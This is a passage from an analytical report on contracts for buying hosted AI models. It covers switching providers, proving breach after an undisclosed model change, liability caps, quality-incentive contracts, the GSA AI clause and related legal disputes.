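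Self-hosting also makes the insurer responsible for safety work that a provider would otherwise do. It has to choose and run the classifiers, watch for new attacks and patch its own defences, and no provider will alert it within 72 hours when an attack works on another company's assistant. If it fine-tunes the model, it must also check that the model still refuses harmful requests. The extra control may be worth this work for a bank with a security team, but a small firm would probably be less safe than it would be using a hosted model with a weak contract.

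Exit assistance is standard in outsourcing, where the old supplier hands over documents and helps train its replacement. In *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, Walter (2026) recommends that AI buyers negotiate a transition period, the export of data and configurations in a usable format, and a right to terminate after a material change. The transition period matters most for the insurer, because the insurer already holds its own prompts and logs.

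If the insurer fine-tuned a downloadable model on Claude's past refund decisions to replace Claude, Anthropic might object under its ban on training competing models, even though the insurer owns those outputs. The contract should expressly permit this fine-tuning.

### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, gives customers in the EU a right to switch providers of "data processing services", wherever the provider is based. It has applied since September 2025. The customer has to give at most two months' notice. The provider must then help with the move and keep the service running, normally for up to 30 days, or up to seven months if it can show that a faster move is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, the provider may not charge for switching.

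It is less clear whether this covers access to a model. The Act defines a data processing service as on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources. Cloud platforms such as Bedrock easily fit this definition. A model sold directly by its developer plausibly fits too, since the customer uses shared machines over a network and pays for what it uses. But a provider could argue that the customer is buying the model's answers rather than computing resources.

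Even if the Act applies, the customer may have to leave behind what it most needs. It can take its inputs and outputs, but the provider may keep its trade secrets, which would include the weights and probably any fine-tuned version of them. The provider's duty to help the customer achieve equivalent functions elsewhere covers only basic infrastructure, such as rented servers and storage. Early termination penalties do not count as switching charges, so a spending commitment can still bind the customer. The insurer's $600,000 estimate includes no fees for taking data out, so the most useful part of the Act for it may be the duty to keep the service running during the move.

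## What can a buyer do when the promise is broken?

Switching providers can prevent future losses, but the buyer needs a claim under its contract to recover money it has already lost.

Suppose the insurer persuaded its provider to sign the draft term. The provider then replaces the model named in Schedule A without telling the insurer. A storm arrives a day or two later, and over the next two weeks 15,000 policyholders ask the assistant about water damage. It wrongly tells 3,000 of them that their policies cover damage from blocked gutters. They hire builders, and the insurer decides to honour what its assistant told them, at an average cost of $10,000 each, or $30 million in total.

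### Proving the claim

The insurer must show that the provider broke a term. The draft's limits on wrong approvals and refusals don't help because they cover only refunds, and here the assistant gave bad advice. The insurer can rely only on the configuration clause, which the provider broke by replacing the model. Anthropic's standard terms contain no promise about how the model behaves, so a claim under them would probably fail at this step.

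The insurer's nightly identity tests show that something changed on the Friday, but the cause may be innocent. The provider's deployment logs would show what it was. An arbitrator can usually order the provider to produce them, but that helps only if they still exist, so the contract should require the provider to keep a record of every change for a couple of years. In a civil claim, the insurer has to show only that a breach is more likely than not.

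The insurer also has to claim against the right company. If it uses Claude on Bedrock, AWS runs the servers and Anthropic sells the model, so each could say the other made the change. A configuration promise from Anthropic should therefore also cover what AWS does with the model.

Next, the insurer must show that the new model caused the wrong answers. Suppose its own staff edited the system prompt in the same week, telling the assistant to sound more reassuring. The independent tester can separate the two changes by putting the same 400 storm questions to every combination of model and prompt. Grading 1,600 answers at ten minutes each would take about 270 hours, or $16,000 of staff time. The results might look like this:

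| Wrong answers about cover | Original prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 6% |
| New model | 18% | 20% |

Of every 20 wrong answers that customers received, 4 would have happened anyway, 2 came from the insurer's edit and 14 came from the new model. On these figures the provider caused 70% of the loss, or $21 million.

Real results could be less clear. If the assistant gave wrong answers 20% of the time with both changes and 4% of the time with either one alone, each side could truthfully say that its own change was harmless by itself. The draft term would then favour the provider, because it excludes failures that occur only after the insurer has departed from Schedule B. The insurer should ask for that exclusion to lapse whenever the provider has departed from Schedule A. The insurer also needs access to the old model, because the top row of the table can't be filled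 in without it. Requiring the provider to keep replaced configurations available to the tester for a year would solve this.

The insurer must then prove its loss. Standard terms exclude indirect losses, and the provider will say that payments to policyholders are indirect. It may add that the insurer chose to make them. The contract can prevent most of this argument by listing the losses that count as direct, such as money the insurer pays to policyholders because of a wrong answer from the model.

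A party that suffers a breach must also take reasonable steps to limit the damage. If the insurer's change alarm went off on the third day and nobody acted on it, an arbitrator might allow only the first three days' losses. With the questions spread evenly over two weeks, those losses are about $6.4 million, and the provider's 70% share is $4.5 million.

These arguments matter less than the liability cap. A cap of 12 months' fees limits the insurer's recovery to $2 million, whether it proves a loss of $4.5 million or $30 million. If it proves the full $30 million, it still bears $28 million of the loss and its lawyers' fees.

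### Comparing the remedies

Contracts offer several remedies besides damages. The table applies each to the storm.

| Remedy | What the insurer gets | What it still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Service credit, 10% of one month's bill | $16,700 | Almost all of the $30 million |
| Price cut of 25% for six months | $250,000 | $29.75 million |
| Refund of a quarter's fees, as in the draft term | $500,000 | $29.5 million |
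| Termination | The right to stop paying | $30 million, plus the cost of moving |
| Damages up to a cap of 12 months' fees | $2 million | $28 million |
| Damages up to a special cap of five years' fees | $10 million | $20 million |

The smaller remedies are easier to obtain. A buyer can claim a credit without proving any loss, because the amount is based on the buyer's bill. Credits hurt the buyer when the contract makes them the only remedy. The draft term leaves open whether the refund of a quarter's fees rules out other claims, and the provider would probably ask for wording that bars them.

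A price cut can do more than a credit if it lasts until the assistant passes its test again. The insurer pays a smaller bill, so the provider would have to start any dispute about the money. The right to terminate helps mainly if the insurer has committed to spend a fixed amount, since Anthropic's customers may already leave at any time. Indiana's right to end its contract was valuable because IBM was still due years of payments.

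Morgan Lewis reports that more deals now require vendors to fix outputs that fall short, and that sophisticated buyers want liability tied to results. If an assistant keeps giving bad advice, an order to restore the old model within a day might help the insurer more than any of the sums in the table. The insurer can ask for a clause that lets an arbitrator make such an order urgently, before deciding who owes what.

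Of the available remedies, a higher cap for named harms comes closest to covering a large loss. Technology contracts already use these for data breaches, and the parties could add "loss caused by serving a model other than the one in Schedule A". If such a loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, raising the cap from $2 million to $10 million would cost the provider an expected $80,000 a year, or 4% of the insurer's fees, which seems affordable. But the provider may replace the model for everyone at once. If 100 customers had the same clause and similar losses, one bad update could cost it an extra $800 million. The provider can reduce that risk by rolling out changes to a few customers at a time, which the customers would also want.

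Arbitration settles who is right, but it doesn't raise the liability cap. The parties can choose an arbitrator who understands statistical tests, and a private hearing keeps the methods used to trick the assistant from becoming public. However, an arbitrator can normally bind only the companies that agreed to the process, so the insurer may need separate cases against its provider and its cloud platform. The grounds for appeal are also narrow. For a simple question, such as whether the assistant failed more than 1% of its tests, the contract can make the independent tester's answer final without arbitration.

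Hardly any disputes between foundation model providers and business customers over a model's behaviour are public. Two likely reasons are private arbitration and low liability caps, since few companies will spend a million dollars on lawyers to recover two million. Buyers therefore have to look at disputes over other kinds of software to see how caps hold up after a supplier's change goes badly wrong.

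### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent its customers a defective update to its Falcon software. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers worldwide. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, and its savings on fuel at $50 million (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

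Delta and CrowdStrike's June 2022 contract limits their liability and excludes indirect losses. Before Delta sued, CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company should owe less than $10 million (Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024)). That is under 2% of what Delta says it lost. CrowdStrike also says Delta recovered slowly because Delta's IT systems were outdated and it refused offers of help.

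Delta's October 2024 complaint against CrowdStrike included a claim for breach of contract but relied heavily on claims from outside the contract, some of which might escape its limits on liability. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let the most important of these continue. One alleges gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. Courts in Georgia and many other states generally won't let a company limit its liability for gross negligence by contract. Delta said that CrowdStrike could have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, and the judge noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong".

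Delta may also pursue a claim for computer trespass, because it says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. The judge narrowed its fraud claim to an alleged promise about unauthorised "back doors". According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, she was not persuaded by Delta's "general arguments" for avoiding the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from suing in negligence for financial losses that its contract already governs.

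The ruling is only weak evidence that Delta will win. Legal experts told Transportation Today that a Georgia judge can dismiss a complaint at that stage only if no claim could possibly succeed (*Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). According to CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the three months to April 2026, the two sides are still exchanging evidence. The outage lasted days, and more than two years later nobody knows whether the cap will hold.

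Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity executive, told Security Management that such caps can leave a customer with "a nominal victory in court" that costs more than it brings in. Delta can afford that risk with $500 million at stake, but the insurer would find it harder to justify for $30 million.

Even without losing in court, CrowdStrike had incurred about $196 million in legal and other expenses from the outage by April 2026, after insurance, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* in its annual report and the later quarterly report. Its settlement offers to customers were too small to matter to its accounts, and its insurers are covering them. So the outage cost CrowdStrike far more than the sum it says it owes Delta, but very little of that money reached customers through settlements.

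An AI buyer can copy Delta's gross negligence argument, which is easier to make when the supplier skipped a check it had promised. A clause that requires testing before every release therefore gives the insurer a standard to point to. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also lifts the liability cap for gross negligence, which avoids an argument about state law. Delta's trespass claim probably doesn't transfer, because CrowdStrike's update ran on Delta's computers, whereas a provider that changes a hosted model is working on its own servers or a cloud platform's. The insurer can't claim that anyone broke into its systems, so it needs an explicit promise that the provider won't change the model without the insurer's agreement.

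### Paying more for careful work

A buyer can also try to make cheating unprofitable, so that it never needs to sue. Providers usually charge the same price per token whatever the quality, so they gain by quietly serving a model that is cheaper to run.

Suppose careful service costs the provider cH per task and passes a quality check with probability p. Cheap service costs cL and passes with probability q. If the buyer pays w for each pass and nothing for a failure, the provider does at least as well by being careful when:

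pw − cH ≥ qw − cL, so w ≥ (cH − cL)/(p − q)

Suppose careful work costs the provider $0.30 per task and passes 70% of the time, while careless work costs $0.06 and passes 50% of the time. The buyer must then pay at least $1.20 per pass for careful work to be as profitable as careless work. This works even if the provider is dishonest, but the buyer pays a careful provider an average of $0.84 per task, nearly three times what the work costs.

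*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) extends this to providers with many models and checks with many possible scores. It shows that designing the cheapest such contract amounts to designing the best statistical test for telling careful answers from cheap ones. In the example, the check wrongly fails 30% of careful answers and wrongly passes 50% of cheap ones. One minus the sum of these error rates is 0.2, which equals p − q. A better check would increase this number and so reduce the payment.

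These contracts also work when the buyer doesn't know the provider's costs, as long as it knows the most that careful service could add to them. If the insurer knew only that careful service costs at most $0.40 more, it would pay $2.00 per pass. In tests on coding and conversation benchmarks, not knowing the costs made the contracts only slightly more expensive. For conversation, where an AI model graded the answers, under the best simple contract the buyer pays nothing for a poor answer, a fixed amount for an ordinary one and extra for an exceptional one.

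The theory assumes that both sides know how often each model earns each score, that money flows only from buyer to provider, and that the amount of work is fixed. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) drops the last assumption, because customers of an AI service can usually leave whenever they like.

A contract can fail to prevent cheating if the customer can leave early. Suppose a customer wants one task done and stops after the first pass. The provider collects $1.20 once, however many attempts it takes. Careful service takes about 1.4 attempts on average and costs $0.43 in total, while cheap service takes two and costs $0.12. The provider makes more by cheating, even though $1.20 was enough to prevent it when the number of tasks was fixed. Paying only if every task passes doesn't work either if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the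 provider never gets paid and so has no reason to spend money on the work.

The solution in *Anytime Contracts* is to pay one sum when the relationship ends, if the whole record fits careful service at least as well as cheap service. The buyer computes a score, much like the one in the insurer's sequential test:

M = (q/p)^passes × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^failures

The provider gets paid if the score M is 1 or less. With the same pass rates, passing seven of ten tasks gives a score of 0.44, so the provider gets paid. Passing six gives 1.02, so it gets nothing. That is harsh, because a careful provider would pass six or fewer about 35% of the time. The parties can agree on a looser threshold so that a careful provider rarely goes unpaid, but the payment then has to be larger.

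Velasevic and colleagues applied the idea to published results for Claude models on 50 software tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 61% at a cost of $27.03, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 50% at $8.05. Because the models differ so much in cost and so little in quality, a payment per pass would fail with customers who stop after one success. Their own contract was designed to stop a provider from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it also made switching to any other Claude model on the leaderboard unprofitable. This is encouraging, but the benchmark is small and the theory compares only two ways of providing the service. The paper also assumes that the buyer has enough bargaining power to impose the terms, perhaps by joining with others, so the insurer would first need to find such partners.

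### Rare harms

These contracts suit frequent, visible failures, such as code that doesn't run, but are much harder to use for rare ones. Suppose careful service causes one harmful answer in 10,000 and cheap service causes two, with the same costs as before. The pass rates now differ by 0.0001, so the payment has to be $2,400 for every harmless answer. For 120,000 decisions a year, the insurer would pay about $288 million.

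Most of that cost comes from the assumption that the provider never pays the buyer. If the provider instead owed $2,400 for each harmful answer, careful service would cost it $0.30 plus an expected penalty of $0.24, and cheap service would cost $0.06 plus $0.48. Both come to $0.54, so a slightly larger penalty would make careful service the better choice. The insurer would pay a little over $0.54 per answer, and a careful provider would owe about $29,000 a year in penalties, far below a $2 million cap. A cap that leaves the insurer with nearly all of a $30 million loss can therefore still allow penalties large enough to deter a provider from choosing cheap service.

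A penalty works only when someone notices the harm. If the insurer catches one bad answer in ten, the penalty for each one it catches has to be $24,000, and the insurer tends to miss harms like refund fraud. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that punishes the other party and isn't a reasonable estimate of the loss. A wrong refund costs the insurer $200, so a $24,000 charge would look like punishment. The parties could call it a price adjustment, but a court may ignore the label.

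Both papers also assume that someone can measure how much worse the cheap service is, but distinguishing a harm rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of graded answers. For a new kind of attack, perhaps neither the provider nor the buyer knows what careful service would achieve. Payment for quality is therefore most useful for stopping a provider from swapping models or skimping on routine work. Preventing these practices may also reduce rare harms.

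### Insurance and guarantees

The insurer could itself buy insurance for the loss that its provider won't bear. An ordinary cyber policy may not cover that loss, since nobody attacked the system during the storm and it never went down. General liability policies mainly cover other people's injuries and damaged property, rather than a company's own financial losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also introduced optional generative AI exclusions for these policies. A company that relies on an old policy should check whether its next renewal adds one.

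A buyer with the right policy may still have to fight its insurer over a claim. Southwest Airlines has been in court with its cyber insurer for years over a large computer failure in 2016. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a judge sided with the airline in January 2026 on the meaning of "but for" in the policy's definition of loss. United Airlines is in a similar dispute over the CrowdStrike outage. Its insurer says that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. A buyer should therefore ask its own insurer how a supplier's credit or settlement would affect its cover before accepting it.

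Performance guarantees avoid some of these disputes, because they pay when a measured result misses a target. The Mosaic and Munich Re cover mentioned earlier works this way. It lets a small vendor make a promise that it couldn't afford to keep alone. The firms that back the promise also have a reason to examine the model before they set the target, and they can charge a vendor more if its model tests badly.

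The €15 million limit would cover about half of the insurer's $30 million loss, if the guarantee paid at all. Suppose the guarantee required 95% accuracy over a quarter, and the assistant normally achieves 96%. In the quarter of the storm, 15,000 of the 300,000 requests were about the storm, and the error rate on those rose from 4% to 20%. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.8 points to 95.2%, so the guarantee would pay nothing. The insurer could ask for separate targets on the questions where mistakes are expensive, but someone would have to identify those questions before the storm.

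An insurer that backs many guarantees on the same model faces the same problem that made providers reluctant, because one bad update could trigger all of them. *TokenBank* (2026), a paper from Nexilume Research, a company building financial contracts for AI services, describes protection contracts with premiums, limits on cover and a reserve to pay claims. It warns that obligations can pile up when several services fail together. The paper's own scheme pays in billing credits, which are useful only to customers that keep using the service.

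### When a regulator enforces the claim

A regulator can act on a false safety claim without being a party to any contract. In 2024 the Texas attorney general acted against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a rate of severe hallucinations below one in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but settled, agreeing to explain how it calculated any such figures. The hospitals were in a similar position to the insurer, as businesses that couldn't easily check the number themselves.

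In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company broke the law.

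The FTC can help a buyer whose contract has an "as is" clause, because the clause doesn't bind the agency. It can obtain records that no customer has a right to see and compare them with what the provider told the public, including in system cards and blog posts that the contract leaves out. If it found that the provider had misled people about a safeguard, it could seek an order that stops the claim and requires evidence for future ones, with fines for breaking the order.

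But the insurer would probably not get its money back. The FTC mainly protects consumers and small businesses, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away its most direct way to get refunds. It also chooses its own cases, and is unlikely to choose a problem that affects one company's refund assistant. The insurer can still prepare to use the results of a case by adding a clause to its contract. The clause would require the provider to report any official finding about its safety claims, and would let the insurer end the contract and recover prepaid fees if the finding concerns a model the insurer uses.

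## What terms have government buyers obtained?

The US government's purchases show how much a strong buyer can get, because it writes its own contract terms and spends far more than a customer paying $2 million a year, which a provider can easily turn down. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the federal government, has written a clause for contracts involving large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. Contracting officers have had to use it in new contracts since 19 October 2026, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), a report in the trade publication FedScoop. GSA adopted the clause as a "deviation" from its regulations, which let it act before the formal rulemaking that will follow.

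### How the GSA clause works

The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, such as a chatbot or an agent, and puts government data through it. It overrides any conflicting terms of service or click-through agreement from the provider, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did this by treating the clause as part of the schedule, which lists what the agency is buying and ranks first when federal contract documents conflict. Anthropic can change its commercial terms by posting a new version, but the new terms would not override the clause on any subject it covers.

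The term closest to a safety promise requires the contractor to notify the agency within seven calendar days of identifying a material change to the model that weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the output less truthful. Zava explains that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. The duty applies even if the model's name stays the same, so it covers version drift, which standard terms leave to the provider.

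However, the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change. For the eleven-month gap that Anthropic found in one of its classifiers, they would have started at the end of the eleven months. A contractor could also argue that an accidental classifier failure was not a "change", since the notice has to state the change's purpose.

Before replacing or discontinuing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the successor while the old model still runs. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash counts as minor, a contractor could fully comply and still give an agency that needs 31 days to adapt its prompts and run its tests less than half that time.

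The government may also run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. In the March draft, GSA treated the benchmarks as government data and accepted no duty to disclose them, so a contractor could not train a model on the questions. Since the clause overrides conflicting terms, an agency can probably test the system with requests that a usage policy forbids without getting separate permission. A private buyer has to negotiate for these rights.

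For agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the actions the system recorded, including which model handled a request, which sources it retrieved and whether human reviewers had access. The agency gets the summary through a documented programming interface. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This limit is sensible because an action log can show whether an agent paid a claim but not why. The duty covers only what the system already does and records. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can offer an interim substitute while it makes best efforts to build the capability.

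The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This duty may not cover an assistant that approves invalid claims, because the clause requires only "reasonable efforts" on accuracy and sets no error rate.

The agency may suspend use of the model at any time. After a termination for cause, the contractor may also owe the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the affected order, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The agency may have a better claim under the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, which have long included a warranty that the goods or services are fit for the purpose the contract describes. Anthropic disclaims that warranty to its private customers. An agency relying on the warranty would need to have described the purpose precisely, and the same federal terms generally exclude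 consequential losses.

### What changed between March and October

GSA published the first draft of its AI data-safeguarding clause on 6 March 2026, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). It published a second draft in June and the final text at the end of September. The terms that vendors disliked most became narrower each time, with one exception.

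| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for "AI capabilities" | Those where a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those that buy a product with a language model as a material feature and put government data through it |
| Firms behind the contractor | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles, from model developer to final vendor | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
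| Political neutrality | No "ideological dogmas" | The same principle, in softer words | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap, and a chance to fix the problem first | At most 25% of the order |

The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. It banned foreign AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft limited the licence to the scope of the contract and replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models under American control. The June draft also protected trade secrets, so contractors did not have to hand over source code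 or weights.

Vendors argued mainly about who should be responsible for a model that another company made. Palantir, which sells data platforms that run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how a third party's model behaves, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality, stop a provider's staff from reading content, or force a provider to disclose an agent's intermediate steps. In an earlier comment on the March draft, the Coalition (2026) warned that heavy burdens could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies "less, not more, secure".

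Palantir's objection has some merit, because an integrator that buys a model "as is" has no promise from the model maker to pass on. But the integrator, not the agency, chooses the model and negotiates with its maker. If the integrator bears no responsibility for the model, nobody in the chain has a reason to ask the maker for better terms.

Critics outside the industry worried more about politics than about weak promises. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final text a significant improvement, but its analyst told Will that an administration could still pressure a vendor by reading the duty of "objectivity" broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but objected to testing them for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody knows what that covers. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar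 at George Washington University, wanted clearer protection for data that reveals how the government works, and GSA adopted a definition close to the one she proposed.

The final clause weakened the change terms only slightly from the March draft. It kept the seven-day notice and the 30-day and 15-day overlaps, and the main loss was the addition of a second "material" to the notice duty.

### When the model maker is out of reach

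Many agencies buy through an integrator, which doesn't decide when a model is retired. Under the final clause, if a third party controls the retirement, the contractor must pass on that firm's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.

If an integrator takes the full five business days, usually a calendar week, to pass on Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice, the agency might have 53 days left. Google announced the retirement of Gemini 3.7 Flash and redirected requests to a new model on the same day, so an integrator could have complied with the clause and still told the agency a week after the switch.

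The flow-down rule leaves a larger gap. Nvidia argued over the summer that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. The final clause counts a firm as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. That makes sense for confidentiality, since a firm that never receives the data cannot leak it, but it works badly for safety, because the model maker knows the most about how to manipulate the model, whether or not it sees any prompts. When AWS runs Claude on Bedrock in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, Anthropic could plausibly argue that the flow-down rule does not apply to it. The agency would then hear about a weakness only if Anthropic chose to tell AWS.

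Even where the clause applies to every firm, the delays can add up. If the model maker, the cloud platform and the integrator each had seven days to report a weakened guardrail after learning of it, the agency might not find out until 21 days after the model maker did. By then, a system making 10,000 decisions a month would have made about 7,000.

### Model clauses in Europe and Australia

Public bodies can choose whether to use the European Commission's model clauses for buying high-risk AI, whereas GSA's officers must use the GSA clause. The Commission's clauses follow the structure of the EU's AI Act and cover risk management, data, documentation, logs and human oversight. They give the buyer more help with explanation and audits than the GSA clause does, because the supplier must cooperate with audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. A supplier that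 finds the system no longer conforms must correct it and tell the buyer.

The Commission's template has weaker numerical terms. Its accuracy annexes are nearly empty, and it contains nothing like the 30-day overlap with a successor model. It also leaves liability to the rest of the contract, so a city that attached the clauses to a provider's standard agreement could get a long list of provider duties but a low cap on what it could recover for a breach.

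Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that cover suppliers' use of AI in their own work, which GSA has largely stopped trying to regulate. The clauses require a supplier to get the buyer's approval before using AI to deliver a service and to keep records of that use. GSA's March draft required contractors to disclose all AI they used in performing a contract, but the final clause does not apply when a contractor uses a model only internally. An Australian agency is therefore more likely to know if a consultant used AI to draft a report that the agency relies on.

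Nobody appears to have enforced any of these clauses in a public case. The GSA clause is less than two months old, so the lack of cases is little evidence of whether it will work. Contractors' disputes with federal agencies usually go to boards or courts that publish their decisions, while most private AI disputes go to confidential arbitration. The first useful rulings on what counts as a weakened guardrail may therefore come from government contracts.

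### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a dispute with the US Department of Defense, it was the supplier that wanted limits on the customer. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The department wanted to be free to use the model for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of its purchasing.

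Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that GSA's March draft followed this "very public breakup". The draft would have settled the same dispute in the government's favour for every AI contractor, by giving the government a licence for any lawful purpose and banning refusals based on a vendor's policies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person. He also argued that AI could combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. The department held that existing law already governed such uses and that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Both arguments are reasonable, since a supplier knows better than its customer where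 its product fails, but elected governments have good reason not to let vendors set military policy.

A major issue in court was whether Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the government argued. Anthropic denied that it could alter or switch off a model the military was already running. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

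Like the insurer, the government worries that the maker of a model it depends on might change it. The insurer can address this with a contract clause that fixes the model's configuration and gives the insurer control over updates. The department might have used a similar clause, but only if it trusted Anthropic to honor it. The department's remedy protects it from Anthropic but leaves it just as dependent on its next supplier.

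The ruling could also make suppliers less candid. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, it rests on a broad reading of the supply-chain security law and may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. A provider that worries about retaliation has less reason to say publicly that its model is unfit for some task, and private buyers rely on those statements too.

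### What a private buyer can copy

Some of the government's terms should now be cheaper for vendors to offer other buyers. A vendor that sells an agent to federal agencies has to give them a way to run benchmarks on the live system and an interface for retrieving action summaries, so the insurer can ask for features the vendor is already building. If the summaries record which model handled each request, they could also reveal a silent redirect like Google's.

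The insurer should tighten the change notice clause rather than copy it word for word. It could require notice of any change to the classifiers and settings listed in its contract, to avoid arguing over what is "material". It could also start the notice period when the first firm in the chain learns of a change, so that three suppliers do not get seven days each. An integrator would accept this only if the model maker had promised it prompt notice, but the insurer can ask to see that promise before choosing the integrator.

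"Reasonable efforts" makes sense for an integrator, which depends on the provider's schedule. A buyer dealing directly with the provider can fairly ask for a fixed 30 days with both models running, because the provider sets that schedule. Zava also suggests checking when the testing tools retire. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November, the day Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's own service, so a team using the OpenAI service to test a replacement for Sonnet 4.5 would have lost both that day.

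The GSA clause is unusually specific about what the contractor must delete when the contract ends, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" and their backups. A private buyer can copy this list almost unchanged. The buyer and provider should agree on the form of the deletion record before signing, because a record that lists only uploaded files would not show whether the provider had deleted a model tuned on customers' claims.

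A private buyer cannot easily copy the government's power to override every conflicting term. It can partly do so by putting its terms in the document that takes precedence, which is the order form at OpenAI and a signed amendment at Anthropic. It also needs a version of the right to suspend that pauses any spending commitment whenever the assistant fails an agreed test.

All these rights are easier to check before signing than after. During a trial, the insurer could run 100 invalid refund requests through the live system, retrieve the action summary for each, and see whether the summaries show which model answered and what it did.

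## Who does the law hold responsible, whatever the contract says?

A contract binds only the companies that signed it, and the people a model harms usually haven't signed any of the contracts between the companies that supply and use it. Suppose a pipe bursts in a policyholder's kitchen. She asks the insurer's AI assistant whether she can switch the electricity back on, and it tells her she can. Water has reached the wiring, and she gets a severe shock. Her treatment and lost earnings come to $400,000.

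Each company could have a truthful defense. The insurer can say that nobody on its staff wrote that answer. The model's provider can say that it never offered the model as an electrical adviser, and that the insurer's system prompt should have ruled out such questions. The cloud platform can say that it only ran the servers.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum counted it among four barriers to accountability for computer systems, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the machine, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, revisits all four for machine learning. A provider that sells its model "as is" and keeps the weights is a clear example of owning software while disclaiming liability.

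Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that selling software as a service has made it harder to hold companies accountable. A vendor once combined other people's components into a finished product and could answer for the result. Now each company controls its own part and runs it for the others. A company can usually see the firm it deals with, and perhaps the next one along, but little beyond that. The paper calls this limit the accountability horizon. Companies also depend on each other unequally, because a provider with many customers needs each of them far less than they need it.

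### Control, knowledge, profit or closeness

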